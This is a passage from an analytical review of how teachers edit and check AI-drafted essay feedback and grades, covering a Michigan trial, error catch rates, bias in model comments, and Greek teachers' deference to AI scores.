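Finally, assistants shortened comments. If a criterion was a simple checklist, such as naming all four types of market failure, they cut the explanation of why the missing item mattered. They also cut acknowledgements of what the student had got partly right. On final drafts, they removed advice about next steps, which was of little use with no revisions left. Two assistants replaced "marginal benefit" with "MB". One of them said that students are busy and tend to skip long comments.

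The same group of assistants made AI comments both longer and shorter, and one assistant is quoted doing both. Many of the additions restored some of the directness that the prompt had removed by telling the model not to reveal answers. With the opposite instruction, the assistants might have deleted answers instead. They didn't necessarily see the lack of directness as a fault in the draft. Several said that adding a hint was easy but writing a question that guides a student without giving away the answer was hard, so they were happy for the model to write the questions.

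In most of these examples, the assistant accepted the AI's judgment that something was missing but changed how the student would be told, so the edits have little to do with catching errors.

### Time saved and essays improved

Grading took about as long with the AI as without it, although one assistant said that feedback would be "much quicker with the AI". Lu and colleagues measured the time between an assistant's first and last action on an essay, which includes breaks and leaves out any reading before the first click. This measure is imprecise, but they used it for both systems. The assistants wrote more in the same time with the AI, so they may have been right that each comment took less effort.

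Students who received feedback prepared with AI wrote revisions that scored about five percentage points higher on the rubric, or half a standard deviation (d = 0.50).

Lu and colleagues then tested whether five of the assistants' actions were linked to better revisions. Only inserting the AI's criticism showed a clear link. Each additional criticism inserted was associated with a final draft score about half a percentage point higher (p = 0.027), after adjusting for the quality of the first draft. Stored comments, AI praise and the assistants' own extra comments showed no such link. This is only weak evidence that assistants should accept more of the AI's criticism.

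Assistants were not randomly assigned to insert more or fewer criticisms, so they may have written more to students who seemed likely to act on feedback. Testing five unrelated actions also gives about a 13% chance of finding at least one link this strong by luck. The number of AI criticisms accounts for little of the overall benefit, since the AI system's estimated advantage fell only from about five percentage points to four when the analysis included these actions.

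A more serious problem is that GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same steps and rubric it used to suggest feedback. Suppose a student writes that buyers have become less willing to pay, and the model marks a criterion as missed because the word "demand" is absent. The assistant sends the model's question, the student adds the word, and the score goes up, even though the student already understood the economics. This could happen more often the more closely an assistant follows the AI.

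Lu and colleagues used the AI as scorer because the assistants' scores varied a good deal from one person to the next, and because an expert who checked 60 essays agreed with the AI on 84.6% of judgments. But they don't report whether the AI was equally accurate for students who had received AI-assisted feedback and those who had not, so its scoring could still have favored one group. A stronger test would have people score the final drafts without knowing which system the assistant had used.

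The closest thing to such a test is an optional quiz the day after the final draft was due. Human graders scored it without knowing which kind of feedback each student had received. Average scores were 59% with AI-assisted feedback and 56% without, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the quality of the final draft. They suggest that one revision gives a student too little practice with each idea to affect a quiz. That may be so, but the trial supports only the claim that students' revisions met more of the criteria, as judged by GPT-4o. Michigan Engineering overstates this result when it says that the AI can "improve learning outcomes".

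The trial also cannot show whether the assistants' corrections and edits helped, because no students received the AI's comments without review.

### Errors, vagueness and length

The Michigan assistants mostly worked with comments that followed a detailed rubric. Teachers elsewhere have worked with less carefully prepared drafts, and their first complaint is often about the content. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) reports a survey of secondary school teachers who tried AI-generated feedback on their students' work. While 57% said the feedback was clear and useful to teachers, students or both, 24% found it vague or unhelpful and 18% found it incorrect or misleading. Many used it as a "first draft". They trusted the scores less, because the AI sometimes changed the point scale from one student to the next or deducted points for things the task didn't require.

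The survey asked for an overall opinion, so it doesn't show how often these teachers corrected anything. But it suggests that a review step designed only to catch false statements would miss the more common complaint, which was vagueness. A vague comment can be accurate and still leave the teacher to work out what the student should do.

Some Tutoria teachers clearly rejected the AI's assessment. Borchers and colleagues describe one who received a draft beginning "Congratulations! You were correct in stating that ..." and changed it to "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." This is odd because Tutoria teachers mark an answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect before the model drafts anything. Either the model overstated a favorable mark or the teacher changed their mind. Another teacher kept the verdict that an answer was correct but replaced the explanation, which assessed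 only the answer's content, with a warning about possible plagiarism.

Fredriksson (2025), *GIFT-AI*, describes a teaching activity for future English teachers at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. The future teachers first wrote their own feedback on a learner's text, then tried several prompts to get feedback on the same text from ChatGPT, and compared the results. Most were hesitant about using ChatGPT for feedback, and their main worry was length. One said there was a lot of feedback and "I would be more selective", and another was "scared that the AI-feedback is too much". Others found the feedback too general or found mistakes in it. One objected that after checking all of the AI's feedback, "I could just give feedback myself."

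In this activity, Fredriksson collected opinions but didn't record what anyone would have sent to a student, so Borchers and colleagues overstate the evidence when they cite it to show that teachers often revise or discard AI suggestions. Of the 22 participants who answered a questionnaire, 17 had never used generative AI to get feedback on a text, and Fredriksson thinks more practice with prompts might have made some of them more positive. Participants also worried about overwhelming students with their own feedback, so this concern wasn't only about AI.

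Still, their concern fits what working teachers do. Tutoria teachers tended to shorten the drafts they edited. The Michigan assistants also trimmed comments, but their students received 286 words of feedback per essay with the AI, compared with 157 without it. Shortening individual comments doesn't keep the total feedback short if the software makes it easy to add more comments.

Assistants didn't always prefer the shorter comment, though. In the think-aloud study, a student described fish as a "non-rival" good, meaning one that many people can use without leaving less for others. The assistant's original comment was "Fish is rival instead of non-rival". The AI's comment explained that tuna is a finite resource, so one person's consumption leaves less for everyone else. The assistant thought the AI's comment was probably better. These teachers seem to dislike length that doesn't help the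 student, such as an explanation of why a checklist item matters.

### Tone and the teacher's own voice

Teachers complained less about the AI's tone than one might expect. The Michigan assistants appreciated that it included praise, which they often lacked time to add to their own comments, and one participant in the think-aloud study would have added a positive comment "just as it is". Lu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1, to rate the final comments from the trial. It classed 97% of those written with AI help as supportive in tone, compared with 81% of those written without. GPT-4.1 may favor the kind of politeness that models produce, but the interviews are consistent with its ratings.

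The future teachers in Gothenburg had a related fear about their own writing. One wanted to be clear without being "mean". A gentle AI draft could be a relief to someone like that, or could make it easier to avoid saying that an essay has a serious problem. The Tutoria teacher who replaced congratulations with "very generic and incomplete" evidently thought that politeness had made the feedback less clear.

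Some Michigan assistants had stock phrases of their own, such as "I would have liked to see you discuss ...", and Lu and colleagues suggest that future systems could learn them. But the assistants were also willing to use other people's words. On first drafts of the second essay, they inserted more stored comments (4.91 per essay) than AI criticisms (4.01). They trusted the stored comments because they knew the course's instructors had approved them, so an assistant might reject a well-written AI comment in favor of a plainer stored one. They also liked stored comments for problems that ran through a whole essay, since a general comment encouraged the student to look for every instance.

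Some schoolteachers had a more personal objection. For *‘They want You to Read Their Work’*, Doyle, Nash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers in England about AI feedback. One said of their students, "I should be the one giving them that feedback." Another thought students would put less effort into their writing if they believed the teacher would just run it through a machine. For these teachers, feedback is partly a way of showing students that someone has read their work, so a better AI draft wouldn't remove the objection.

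These interviews are a poor guide to what teachers would do with a real draft. The researchers chose mainly teachers with little experience of AI. The demonstration tool covered only spelling, punctuation, grammar and vocabulary in the work of eight- and nine-year-olds, and four of the 12 interviewees hadn't looked at it before the interview. The Michigan assistants, who used their system for weeks, talked much more about particular sentences and much less about the teacher's role. The difference in jobs may explain some of this, because a university assistant who sees a student for one semester has less of a relationship to protect.

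### A comment that doesn't fit the lesson

An AI comment can be correct, short and friendly but still wrong for the class. In the think-aloud study, Lu and colleagues found that assistants considered what students had been taught. One noticed that a student had used concepts from outside the scope of the assignment, which the AI had missed, and pointed out that this is hard to know without knowing what the class has covered. In another case, the AI asked for more detail on a point because the rubric listed it. The assistant said students didn't need to elaborate because, by that stage of the semester, they had already shown they could identify the point.

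Assistants also commented on things the rubric left out, such as a confusing sentence or a solution unrelated to the problem it was meant to solve. In the later trial, they added an average of 1.27 comments per essay beyond those attached to the criteria. These additions show what the assistants thought the AI drafts, taken together, had missed, although they don't count as edits to a draft.

Giving the model more course material helps, but it doesn't fix all of the feedback. In *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics*, Zheldibayeva, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) studied the tool CyberScholar with five teachers and 143 students in US middle and high schools. The tool drew on the teachers' own rubrics, materials and sample essays. The teachers said it saved them time, but participants still noticed feedback that didn't match what the assignment asked for. Students received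 the feedback directly, so teachers could not remove mismatched feedback first.

Newer models may more often suggest mechanical fixes, such as correcting a spelling, where teachers would request a different kind of revision. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared 3,021 comments that 61 experienced English teachers had written on school essays with comments from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Mechanical fixes appeared in 48% of the teachers' comments and 73% of the models'. Asking the models for more varied responses changed the wording of their comments more than the kind of revision requested.

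The models in that study saw the essay and the assignment but had no detailed rubric like the one in Michigan, which would have kept their comments on the economics. No teacher reviewed the comments, so we don't know how many a teacher would have sent. But a teacher who had spent the week on counterarguments would find little to correct in drafted comments that were mostly about spelling and punctuation. To give feedback on the week's lesson, the teacher would have to discard most of them and write comments about counterarguments from scratch.

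## Which errors teachers catch and which they miss

The Michigan assistants overrode the AI on roughly one criterion in ten. That rate doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes they caught, because a log of overrides doesn't record whether each change was right.

A log of how many judgments a teacher changed isn't enough to work out how many errors the teacher caught. Suppose a model makes 100 rubric judgments, 15 of them wrong, and the teacher changes 11. If all 11 changes correct a mistake, the teacher has caught 73% of the errors. If only six do, the teacher has caught 40% and has also replaced five correct judgments with wrong ones.

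It takes two rates to tell these cases apart:

Catch rate = faulty AI drafts that the teacher corrects or discards ÷ all faulty AI drafts

False override rate = sound AI judgments that the teacher replaces with worse ones ÷ all sound AI judgments

The table compares these two teachers with one who flips 11 judgments at random.

| The teacher's 11 changes | Errors caught | Catch rate | Sound judgments spoiled | False override rate | Wrong judgments after review |
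|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 11 | 73% | 0 | 0% | 4 |
| Six correct | 6 | 40% | 5 | 6% | 14 |
| Random (average) | 1.65 | 11% | 9.35 | 11% | 22.7 |

The teacher who corrects six of the model's 15 errors still leaves 14 wrong judgments, because the teacher also wrongly changes five of its 85 sound ones. A false override rate of 6% nearly offsets the six corrections because sound judgments far outnumber errors.

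Neither rate can come from a log alone. Someone has to establish independently which of the AI's judgments were wrong.

### Errors left standing in the Michigan trial

Lu and colleagues had an expert check FeedbackWriter's AI scoring of 60 essays, which gives a rough independent standard for the assistants' edits. The expert disagreed with 15.4% of the 2,100 judgments checked, while the assistants in the trial changed 11.3% of those they reviewed. If the AI's judgments were wrong as often in the trial as in the expert's sample, the assistants left at least 4 wrong judgments in every 100 unchanged, or about 1,000 in total, even if every change they made was right.

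The true number could well be higher. If 2 of the 11 changes per 100 judgments were false overrides, about 8 wrong judgments would remain. Lu and colleagues also give another count of the changes, equal to about 8% of judgments. By that count, at least 7 wrong judgments per 100 would remain.

The estimate assumes that the drafting system made errors at about the same rate as the scorer. That is likely because the two worked the same way, but the expert didn't check the drafts the assistants saw. The sample was also small, at sixty essays, and another expert might read the rubric differently. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the expert only about one percentage point more often than GPT-4o did. The models may share a weakness, or some of the 15% may reflect disagreement about what the rubric means.

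The check also complicates the idea that clearer rubrics explain why assistants changed so few judgments on the second essay (about 2%, versus 13% on the first). The expert checked 30 of each essay, so the AI's error rates on the two should average about 15.4%. If the AI was wrong on only 2% of the second essay's criteria, it must have been wrong on nearly 29% of the first's, more than twice the share that assistants changed. If its error rate on the first essay was lower than that, its rate on the second was above 2%, and assistants left some of those errors uncorrected.

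GPT-4.1 rated 97.6% of the points in the AI-assisted comments that students received as accurate, compared with 96.0% in comments written without AI. These ratings cover only the comments that assistants sent. If the model wrongly passed a criterion and the assistant didn't notice, there was often no comment to rate.

### How visible each kind of error is

Teachers can relatively easily spot a criterion that the AI wrongly marks as unmet, because one passage in the essay can prove the AI wrong. They still have to find that passage, which may not be the one the AI highlighted. When Tan and colleagues had three models check the accuracy of comments on essays, the models often disagreed about comments that overlooked something elsewhere in the essay.

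A criterion wrongly marked as met is harder to catch than one wrongly marked as unmet. The Michigan assistants who preferred a strict AI recognized this, and one told Lu and colleagues, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something."

The expert check suggests that GPT-4o tended to be too strict. An unpublished estimate, reconstructed from the check's results and the average essay scores, is that 9 or 10 of the 15 errors per 100 judgments were too strict and 5 to 7 were too lenient. The assistants may have caught most of the strict errors and missed most of the lenient ones. That would roughly match the number of judgments they changed, but it is a guess because the published counts don't show which way the changes went.

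Students may not catch the lenient errors either. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues had an automatic grader make deliberate mistakes. Marking wrong answers as right harmed learning, because students were less likely to suspect an error when the grader marked their answers correct.

AI grading seems least reliable on partly correct work. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) compared AI and expert grades for about 800 high school students' answers to two biology questions. The AI disagreed with the expert mostly on answers of middling quality, while a second human expert showed no such pattern. Giving the AI more examples from the task reduced the problem but didn't remove it. If the same is true of essays, a teacher with little time should check the AI's judgments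 more closely on middling essays than on the best and worst.

Problems that the AI's draft feedback never mentions are even harder for teachers to find. They are also harder to count, because calculating a catch rate for omissions requires first listing everything wrong with the essay. A long rubric helps because the model has to consider every item on it, but teachers must still find any problems the rubric leaves out themselves.

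Teachers also miss mistakes when they work without AI. In the think-aloud sessions, some Michigan assistants found mistakes they had missed in essays they had already marked. During the trial, several who had marked first drafts without AI noticed what they had missed only when they graded the final drafts. AI-drafted feedback can therefore reduce the total number of missed problems even if the teacher adds nothing to it.

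Models also invent things. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) distinguishes feedback that misreads the student's work, feedback that contradicts itself, and feedback that gets the subject wrong. A teacher can catch an invented quotation by searching the essay for it. Contradictory advice, such as telling a student to both cut and expand the introduction, is obvious when a teacher reads the comments together but easy to miss when they review each one separately. Teachers may miss a false statement about a subject they don't know well, which could easily be the case for an English teacher reviewing feedback on an essay about vaccines.

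With a vague comment, such as "Develop this idea further", the catch rate depends on whether the researcher counts vagueness as an error.

### What happens when researchers plant errors

The most direct way to measure how many errors teachers catch is to plant known errors and count the ones they notice. No study appears to have done this with teachers reviewing AI comments on student essays. Dey et al. studied how students, rather than teachers, handled errors in AI feedback on their science writing. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) planted wrong scores rather than faulty comments.

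The closest substitute is a study of teaching videos. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5. The reviewers then saw an AI's score and reasoning for each criterion, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them about these changes.

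The reviewers caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, if a clear statement of disagreement counts as a catch. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI's sound scores.

At those rates, teacher review would protect poorly against AI errors. If a model is wrong on 15 of 100 judgments, a teacher with a 44% catch rate and a 10% false override rate will fix 6.6 errors and create 8.5 new ones, leaving nearly 17 wrong instead of 15. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since people don't act on every disagreement. The reference scores also came from a single researcher who had seen the AI's commentary, so some disagreements counted as false alarms may have been reasonable objections.

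The reviewers caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh, the reverse of what the Michigan assistants would have predicted. There were only nine generous errors and 17 harsh ones, so a few unusually obvious errors could explain the difference. Differences in procedure may also matter. Dong and colleagues' reviewers had already scored each video themselves and had to respond to every AI score, while an assistant using FeedbackWriter could skip a criterion marked as met.

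The reviewers revised their own scores in only 21% of cases with a planted error. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people often recognize a problem without acting on it. But a reviewer whose original score was right had no reason to change it.

One of the unaltered AI scores shows how a false override can happen. The AI flagged a biology video for saying that DNA replicates in prophase I, a stage of cell division, when it replicates earlier. All 12 reviewers initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, so any who trusted that first impression would have rejected a sound criticism.

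Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, used realistic AI mistakes. They asked 47 trained tutors to judge whether short messages praising a student were effective, sometimes showing them GPT-4's verdict. They chose the items so that the verdict was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the tutors caught the mistake 34% of the time.

Even without AI, the tutors got 52% of these items wrong, compared with about 30% of all items. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, kept only planted errors that a reviewer could verify from the video. Planted errors may therefore be easier to catch than a model's real ones.

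The tutors' averages also imply that they rejected about one in five of the AI's correct verdicts. They were right on 70% of items, fewer than if they had accepted every verdict. They were judging a sentence or two of praise, at about six seconds per item, so their results are a poor guide to how a teacher would handle comments on an essay.

### Bias that doesn't show in a single draft

A teacher who sees only one version of the feedback cannot detect some faults. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) tested whether AI comments on an essay change depending on how the student is described. The Stanford University study used 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders, half about compulsory community service and half arguing that a face-like landform on Mars is natural.

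Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama) commented on each essay, first with no information about the student. They then commented on it 12 more times, each time with a one-sentence description of the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class."

For each of eight descriptions of students, the researchers identified the 20 words that most distinguished the resulting comments from those in a comparison group. For example, they compared comments for Black students with comments for white students, and the words for Black students included "powerful", "perspective" and "systemic". The words for English learners included "spelling", "verb" and "apostrophe". The researchers then measured what share of the feedback these words made up, ignoring common words and words about the essay topic.

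| Description of the student | Share of feedback without the description | Estimated share with it | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 180% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 118% |
| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% | 74% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% | 9% |

The 180% increase means that words from the list went from about one in every 100 words of feedback to only about three. The researchers also chose those words using the same feedback in which they measured the increase, so some increase was almost certain.

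How the comments changed is more worrying than how much they changed. Comments for students described as English learners used words such as "evidence", "argument" and "counterargument" less often. Comments for students described as Black used "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often than those for white students. The researchers conclude that some groups received more praise and less substantive criticism, but they counted words and didn't test whether the comments were wrong or would have taught students less.

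A teacher would have little chance of catching this. Telling a student who wrote "i" to capitalize it is correct, and the teacher never sees the comment about the essay's argument that the model might have written if given a different description. The Hechinger Report also notes that the differences are hard to notice in one piece of feedback but clear across hundreds of essays. It reports Tan's recommendation that teachers review AI feedback before passing it on. That could remove a blatant stereotype, such as the comment telling a student to write about how volunteering benefits "girls like us", but it would do much less about a gradual shift from argument to grammar.

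Few teachers would type a student's race into a prompt. When the researchers gave the models only a name associated with a race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent. But a school platform might supply a student's language status or past achievement automatically.

In *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, Sparks (2026) notes that the study didn't include the newest models. She also describes a Texas teacher, Katrina Sacurom, who avoids the issue by leaving out background information and giving the AI a specific goal, such as helping a student who usually writes one to three sentences work toward four or five.

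Repetition is another fault that only appears across drafts. Tan and colleagues found that models' comments on the same assignment were 27% to 50% more similar to one another in meaning than experienced teachers' comments were. Each comment might be fine by itself, but a teacher who reviews a few essays a night may not notice that the whole class is getting much the same advice.

### Low scores for grammar and informal style

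Models can also be consistently harsh about particular features of writing. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared human scores with those of five open-weight (downloadable) models. On 6,482 essays by English learners, the best model scored grammar an average of 1.04 points lower than the human raters did on a scale from 1 to 5, but scored how well the essay held together only 0.12 points lower. Giving the model the full rubric barely narrowed the grammar gap, to 0.95 points, and widened the other gap to 0.55 points.

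A teacher who would have given an essay 3.5 for grammar might see a suggested 2.5, notice several mistakes, and find the lower score reasonable. But the model is so consistently harsh that a small test can reveal the pattern. For most combinations of model and criterion on these essays, Kucia and colleagues could detect the bias with only five essays. A teacher could therefore score a few essays before looking at the AI's scores, then check whether the AI's are always lower. This works only for large, steady differences. In other sets of essays, the researchers sometimes needed hundreds to detect a bias.

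The model may have been harsh partly because nobody told it that the writers were English learners, while human raters often adjust their expectations for such writers. But adding that information could shift the model's comments toward grammar and away from argument, as it did in the Stanford study.

Telling a model to ignore style may not work either. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 20 essay prompts, then rewrote each one with grammar mistakes, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They tried to keep the content the same and told two models to grade only the content, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points each model took off on average.

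| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |

The same changes made little difference to most scores in mathematics and programming, where a correct answer is easier to separate from how a student expresses it. Rewriting an essay's argument in slang can also make it less precise, so some of the lost points may reflect a real change in content. The experiment was small, and both models are now old. Jadhav and colleagues didn't ask teachers to review the scores, so their results don't show how many of these deductions a teacher would have reversed.

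## Whether teachers defer to a judgment because it comes from AI

Teachers who leave an unfairly low AI score unchanged may be deferring to the AI, or they may be just as reluctant to change a colleague's score. To find out which, Goulas and colleagues showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a wrong score and varied who had supposedly given it.

### One wrong score with two labels

Each teacher saw a student's five-part response to one exercise in the teacher's own field, such as mathematics or Modern Greek. A list showed which parts were correct, and the work had a score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given this score, and the others read that an AI grading system had.

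The 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four parts right, so the fair score was 8. In the lenient version, the student had only one part right, so the fair score was 2. The teacher then entered the score they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

Grading fairness gap = |teacher's score − fair score|

A teacher who raises the harsh 5 to 6.5 leaves a gap of |6.5 − 8| = 1.5. Keeping the 5 leaves a gap of 3, and raising it to 8 leaves no gap.

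| Version | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair score 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (fair score 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers shown the harsh score ended up further from the fair score if they thought the harsh score came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap by 22%, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is only 0.20, or about 14%. The adjustment accounts for characteristics such as subject, county, age and experience, which can differ between groups by chance even after random assignment. This is a standard method, but it increases the estimate by half, so the two percentages should be reported together.

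An average also doesn't show how many teachers the label affected. A difference of 0.20 could mean that about seven more teachers in every 100 left the 5 alone instead of giving an 8, or that every teacher gave a fifth of a point less.

With the lenient score, the researchers found no detectable difference between the labels. The confidence interval is so wide, though, that it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. The evidence that direction matters is therefore weaker than the evidence that the label matters for harsh scores. A rough calculation from the two confidence intervals puts the contrast between the versions at about 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual threshold for significance. Goulas and colleagues report that a model combining both versions does find a significant contrast. (The rough calculation treats the two estimates as independent, although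 the teachers came from the same counties.)

The trial's registration is another reason for some caution. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), registered in December 2024, describes a plan to survey 600 teachers in two groups and compare how close their scores came to the first grader's. The public entry doesn't mention splitting the results by harsh and lenient scores, although part of the entry is private. Without the split, there would have been little to report. If nearly all the teachers' scores fell between the 5 and the fair score, teachers ended up an average of 1.30 points from the AI's 5 and 1.34 points from the colleague's. The split is sensible because opposite effects can cancel out in an average, but it makes a replication more important.

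### The pull of the 5 itself

With either the colleague's label or the AI's, teachers gave scores far from the fair one, even though they had a list of which parts were right. Assuming few teachers went above 8, their average score in the harsh version was about 6.6 with the colleague's label and 6.4 with the AI's, roughly halfway from the suggested score to the fair one. In the lenient version, they moved less than halfway, to an average of just under 4.

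This looks like anchoring, since most of the gap under the AI label also appeared under the colleague label. In the harsh version, 1.38 of the 1.58 points (87%) appeared under both, and the share is still about 82% if the AI label's effect was the adjusted 0.30. The moderators of politics exams described earlier also stayed close to the first marker's grade, with no AI involved.

When the AI was too lenient, the gap that remained (1.81) was larger than when it was too harsh, although Goulas and colleagues write that skepticism led teachers to "fully close the gap" in the lenient case. Teachers were no worse at correcting a lenient AI than a lenient colleague, but they weren't good at correcting either.

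Anchoring may not explain all of this. The experiment had no group that scored the work without seeing a suggestion, so we don't know what scores teachers would have given on their own. Some may have awarded partial credit for wrong answers, or counted some parts more than others. A 5 is also the middle of the scale, so teachers who avoid extreme scores will score closer to it with or without a suggestion.

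Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a follow-up in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*. It compares teachers who see no suggested score with teachers who see an AI's score, with or without an explanation. For some of the student work, it also varies whether the AI's score is right. This design should measure much better how a suggested score influences teachers. But it doesn't label any scores as a colleague's, so it won't show how much of that influence is specific to AI. The registry entry lists no results.

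### Distrust in the same teachers

The Greek teachers were neutral to mildly negative about AI grading, on average. After the scoring task, they answered questions on a scale from −5 to +5. Their agreement that AI can grade fairly averaged 0.03, their willingness to let it grade averaged −1.03, and their view of whether it was ethically acceptable averaged −1.33. They were more comfortable with AI for planning, and 48% used it at least weekly to prepare lessons.

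In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said the most surprising finding was the difference between what the teachers said about AI and how they behaved. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," she said.

The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because the teachers who deferred were not necessarily the ones who objected to AI grading. Opinions varied widely, with standard deviations of about 3 points, so many teachers must have favored AI grading.

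About three in four of the written comments that expressed reservations concerned moral questions or a student's individual circumstances. One teacher, for example, asked whether an AI could take account of an absence due to illness. The exercise included only five answers and a list of which were right, so these issues didn't arise. Teachers who raised them may still have expected an AI to count correct answers reliably.

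### Does harshness look like competence?

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see a strict AI as competent. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, here the teacher's opinion of the grader. After entering a score, teachers rated the colleague or AI on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility, and whether they could understand its reasoning.

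For each rating, the analysis multiplies how much the AI label changes the rating by how strongly the rating is linked to the gap. The product is the indirect effect, and the rest of the label's effect on the gap is the direct effect.

With the harsh score, the indirect effect through ability was 0.218, which the researchers report as 73% of the total. The indirect effect through responsibility was 0.143, or about 47%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the analysis took each rating separately, and someone who thinks a grader is able will usually also think it responsible.

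A more serious problem is that the explanation seems to conflict with the paper's own ability ratings. Goulas and colleagues say that the AI label raised perceived ability, and that higher perceived ability went with a wider gap. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both versions. If the AI label lowered the ability rating, the indirect effect can be positive only if higher ratings went with smaller gaps. For example, if the label lowered the rating by one point, the gap would have to be 0.218 points smaller for each extra point of perceived ability. Teachers who thought more highly of the grader would then have corrected it more, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation. The other controls in the model could in theory reverse this difference in ratings, but that would be surprising in a randomized experiment.

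Teachers rated a lenient colleague higher than a harsh one, but rated the AI about the same in both cases. This suggests that they may have been reacting to the colleague. A colleague who gives a 5 for work worth 8 seems unkind or careless, which may make a teacher readier to step in, while an AI that does the same may just seem to be following its rules. Megalokonomou gives a different explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, saying of AI that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence". If that were right, the AI's ratings should have been higher when it was strict.

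Neither account is well established, because teachers rated the grader after they had entered a score. Someone who has just left a 5 in place has a reason to describe the grader as competent, so the rating could be a result of the decision rather than its cause. Goulas and colleagues accept that the analysis is only suggestive, and propose experiments that vary what teachers know about the grader's record. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?*, have also registered a trial that randomly varies the strictness of AI recommendations.

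### Teachers' trust in six countries

Surveys of trust can't establish what teachers do, but they give some idea of how far Greek teachers' attitudes might resemble those elsewhere. For *What Explains Teachers' Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?*, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2024) surveyed 508 school teachers between November 2022 and June 2023. To measure trust, they averaged each teacher's answers to nine statements, such as "I fully trust using AI-based educational technology in my classroom," on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

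| Country | Teachers | Trust | Perceived benefits | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 99 | 3.71 | 3.97 | 3.14 |
| Brazil | 41 | 3.69 | 4.02 | 2.91 |
| Japan | 87 | 3.35 | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Sweden | 111 | 3.21 | 3.77 | 3.33 |
| Norway | 102 | 2.98 | 3.56 | 3.68 |
| United States | 68 | 2.93 | 3.43 | 3.66 |
| All | 508 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 3.33 |

Even the American teachers, who trusted AI least, on balance saw benefits in it. Their low trust went with high concern. Across the whole sample, perceived benefits and concerns together accounted for 49% of the variation in trust. Teachers who felt more confident using and discussing AI, or who described it more accurately, trusted it more. Viberg and colleagues found no differences in trust by age, gender or level of education.

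The ranking of countries is weaker evidence of national differences than it seems, because the samples were narrow. All the American teachers came from one school district in upstate New York, and the Norwegians came from five schools. Many of the Israelis belonged to professional development groups for science and mathematics teachers, who may be unusually open to new technology. The survey also began in the month ChatGPT appeared, so many of the teachers probably had little or no experience of a language model commenting on student writing.

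More importantly, the questions were about AI in the classroom generally, and a teacher may trust an AI to notice which students are off task but not to grade essays. The Greek experiment also suggests that a low trust score doesn't imply careful checking. *Training for Scrutiny Without Cost to Adoption*, a study of teachers in Karnataka, India, has the same limitation. After training in how to verify AI output, teachers reported being more inclined to scrutinize it (d = 0.52, a medium-sized change). The researchers point out that they measured this inclination and not whether teachers detected more errors.

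### From a score to a written comment

Teachers could defer in the same way when they use AI for feedback, as Megalokonomou suggests, but the Greek experiment didn't test this. Reviewing a comment also differs from reviewing a score in ways that might matter.

A teacher torn between scores of 5 and 8 can compromise by entering 6.5, and compromises like that probably account for much of the gap in the experiment. It's harder to compromise on a comment that says an essay has no counterargument. A teacher who finds the counterargument in the fourth paragraph will probably delete the comment, whatever its source. But a comment also comes with reasons, and a fluent reason for a wrong judgment may persuade a teacher who would have questioned a score alone.

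Teachers seem to treat AI-drafted comments and scores differently. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), even teachers who were critical of the AI valued it for quick initial feedback that they could refine. One engineering teacher compared it to a new teaching assistant, but added, "I still review and make final grading decisions." Another teacher wanted the comments to reflect how they would respond to a student. Teachers with that standard will sometimes reject a sound comment because it isn't what they would have said, a reason that has no obvious equivalent for scores.

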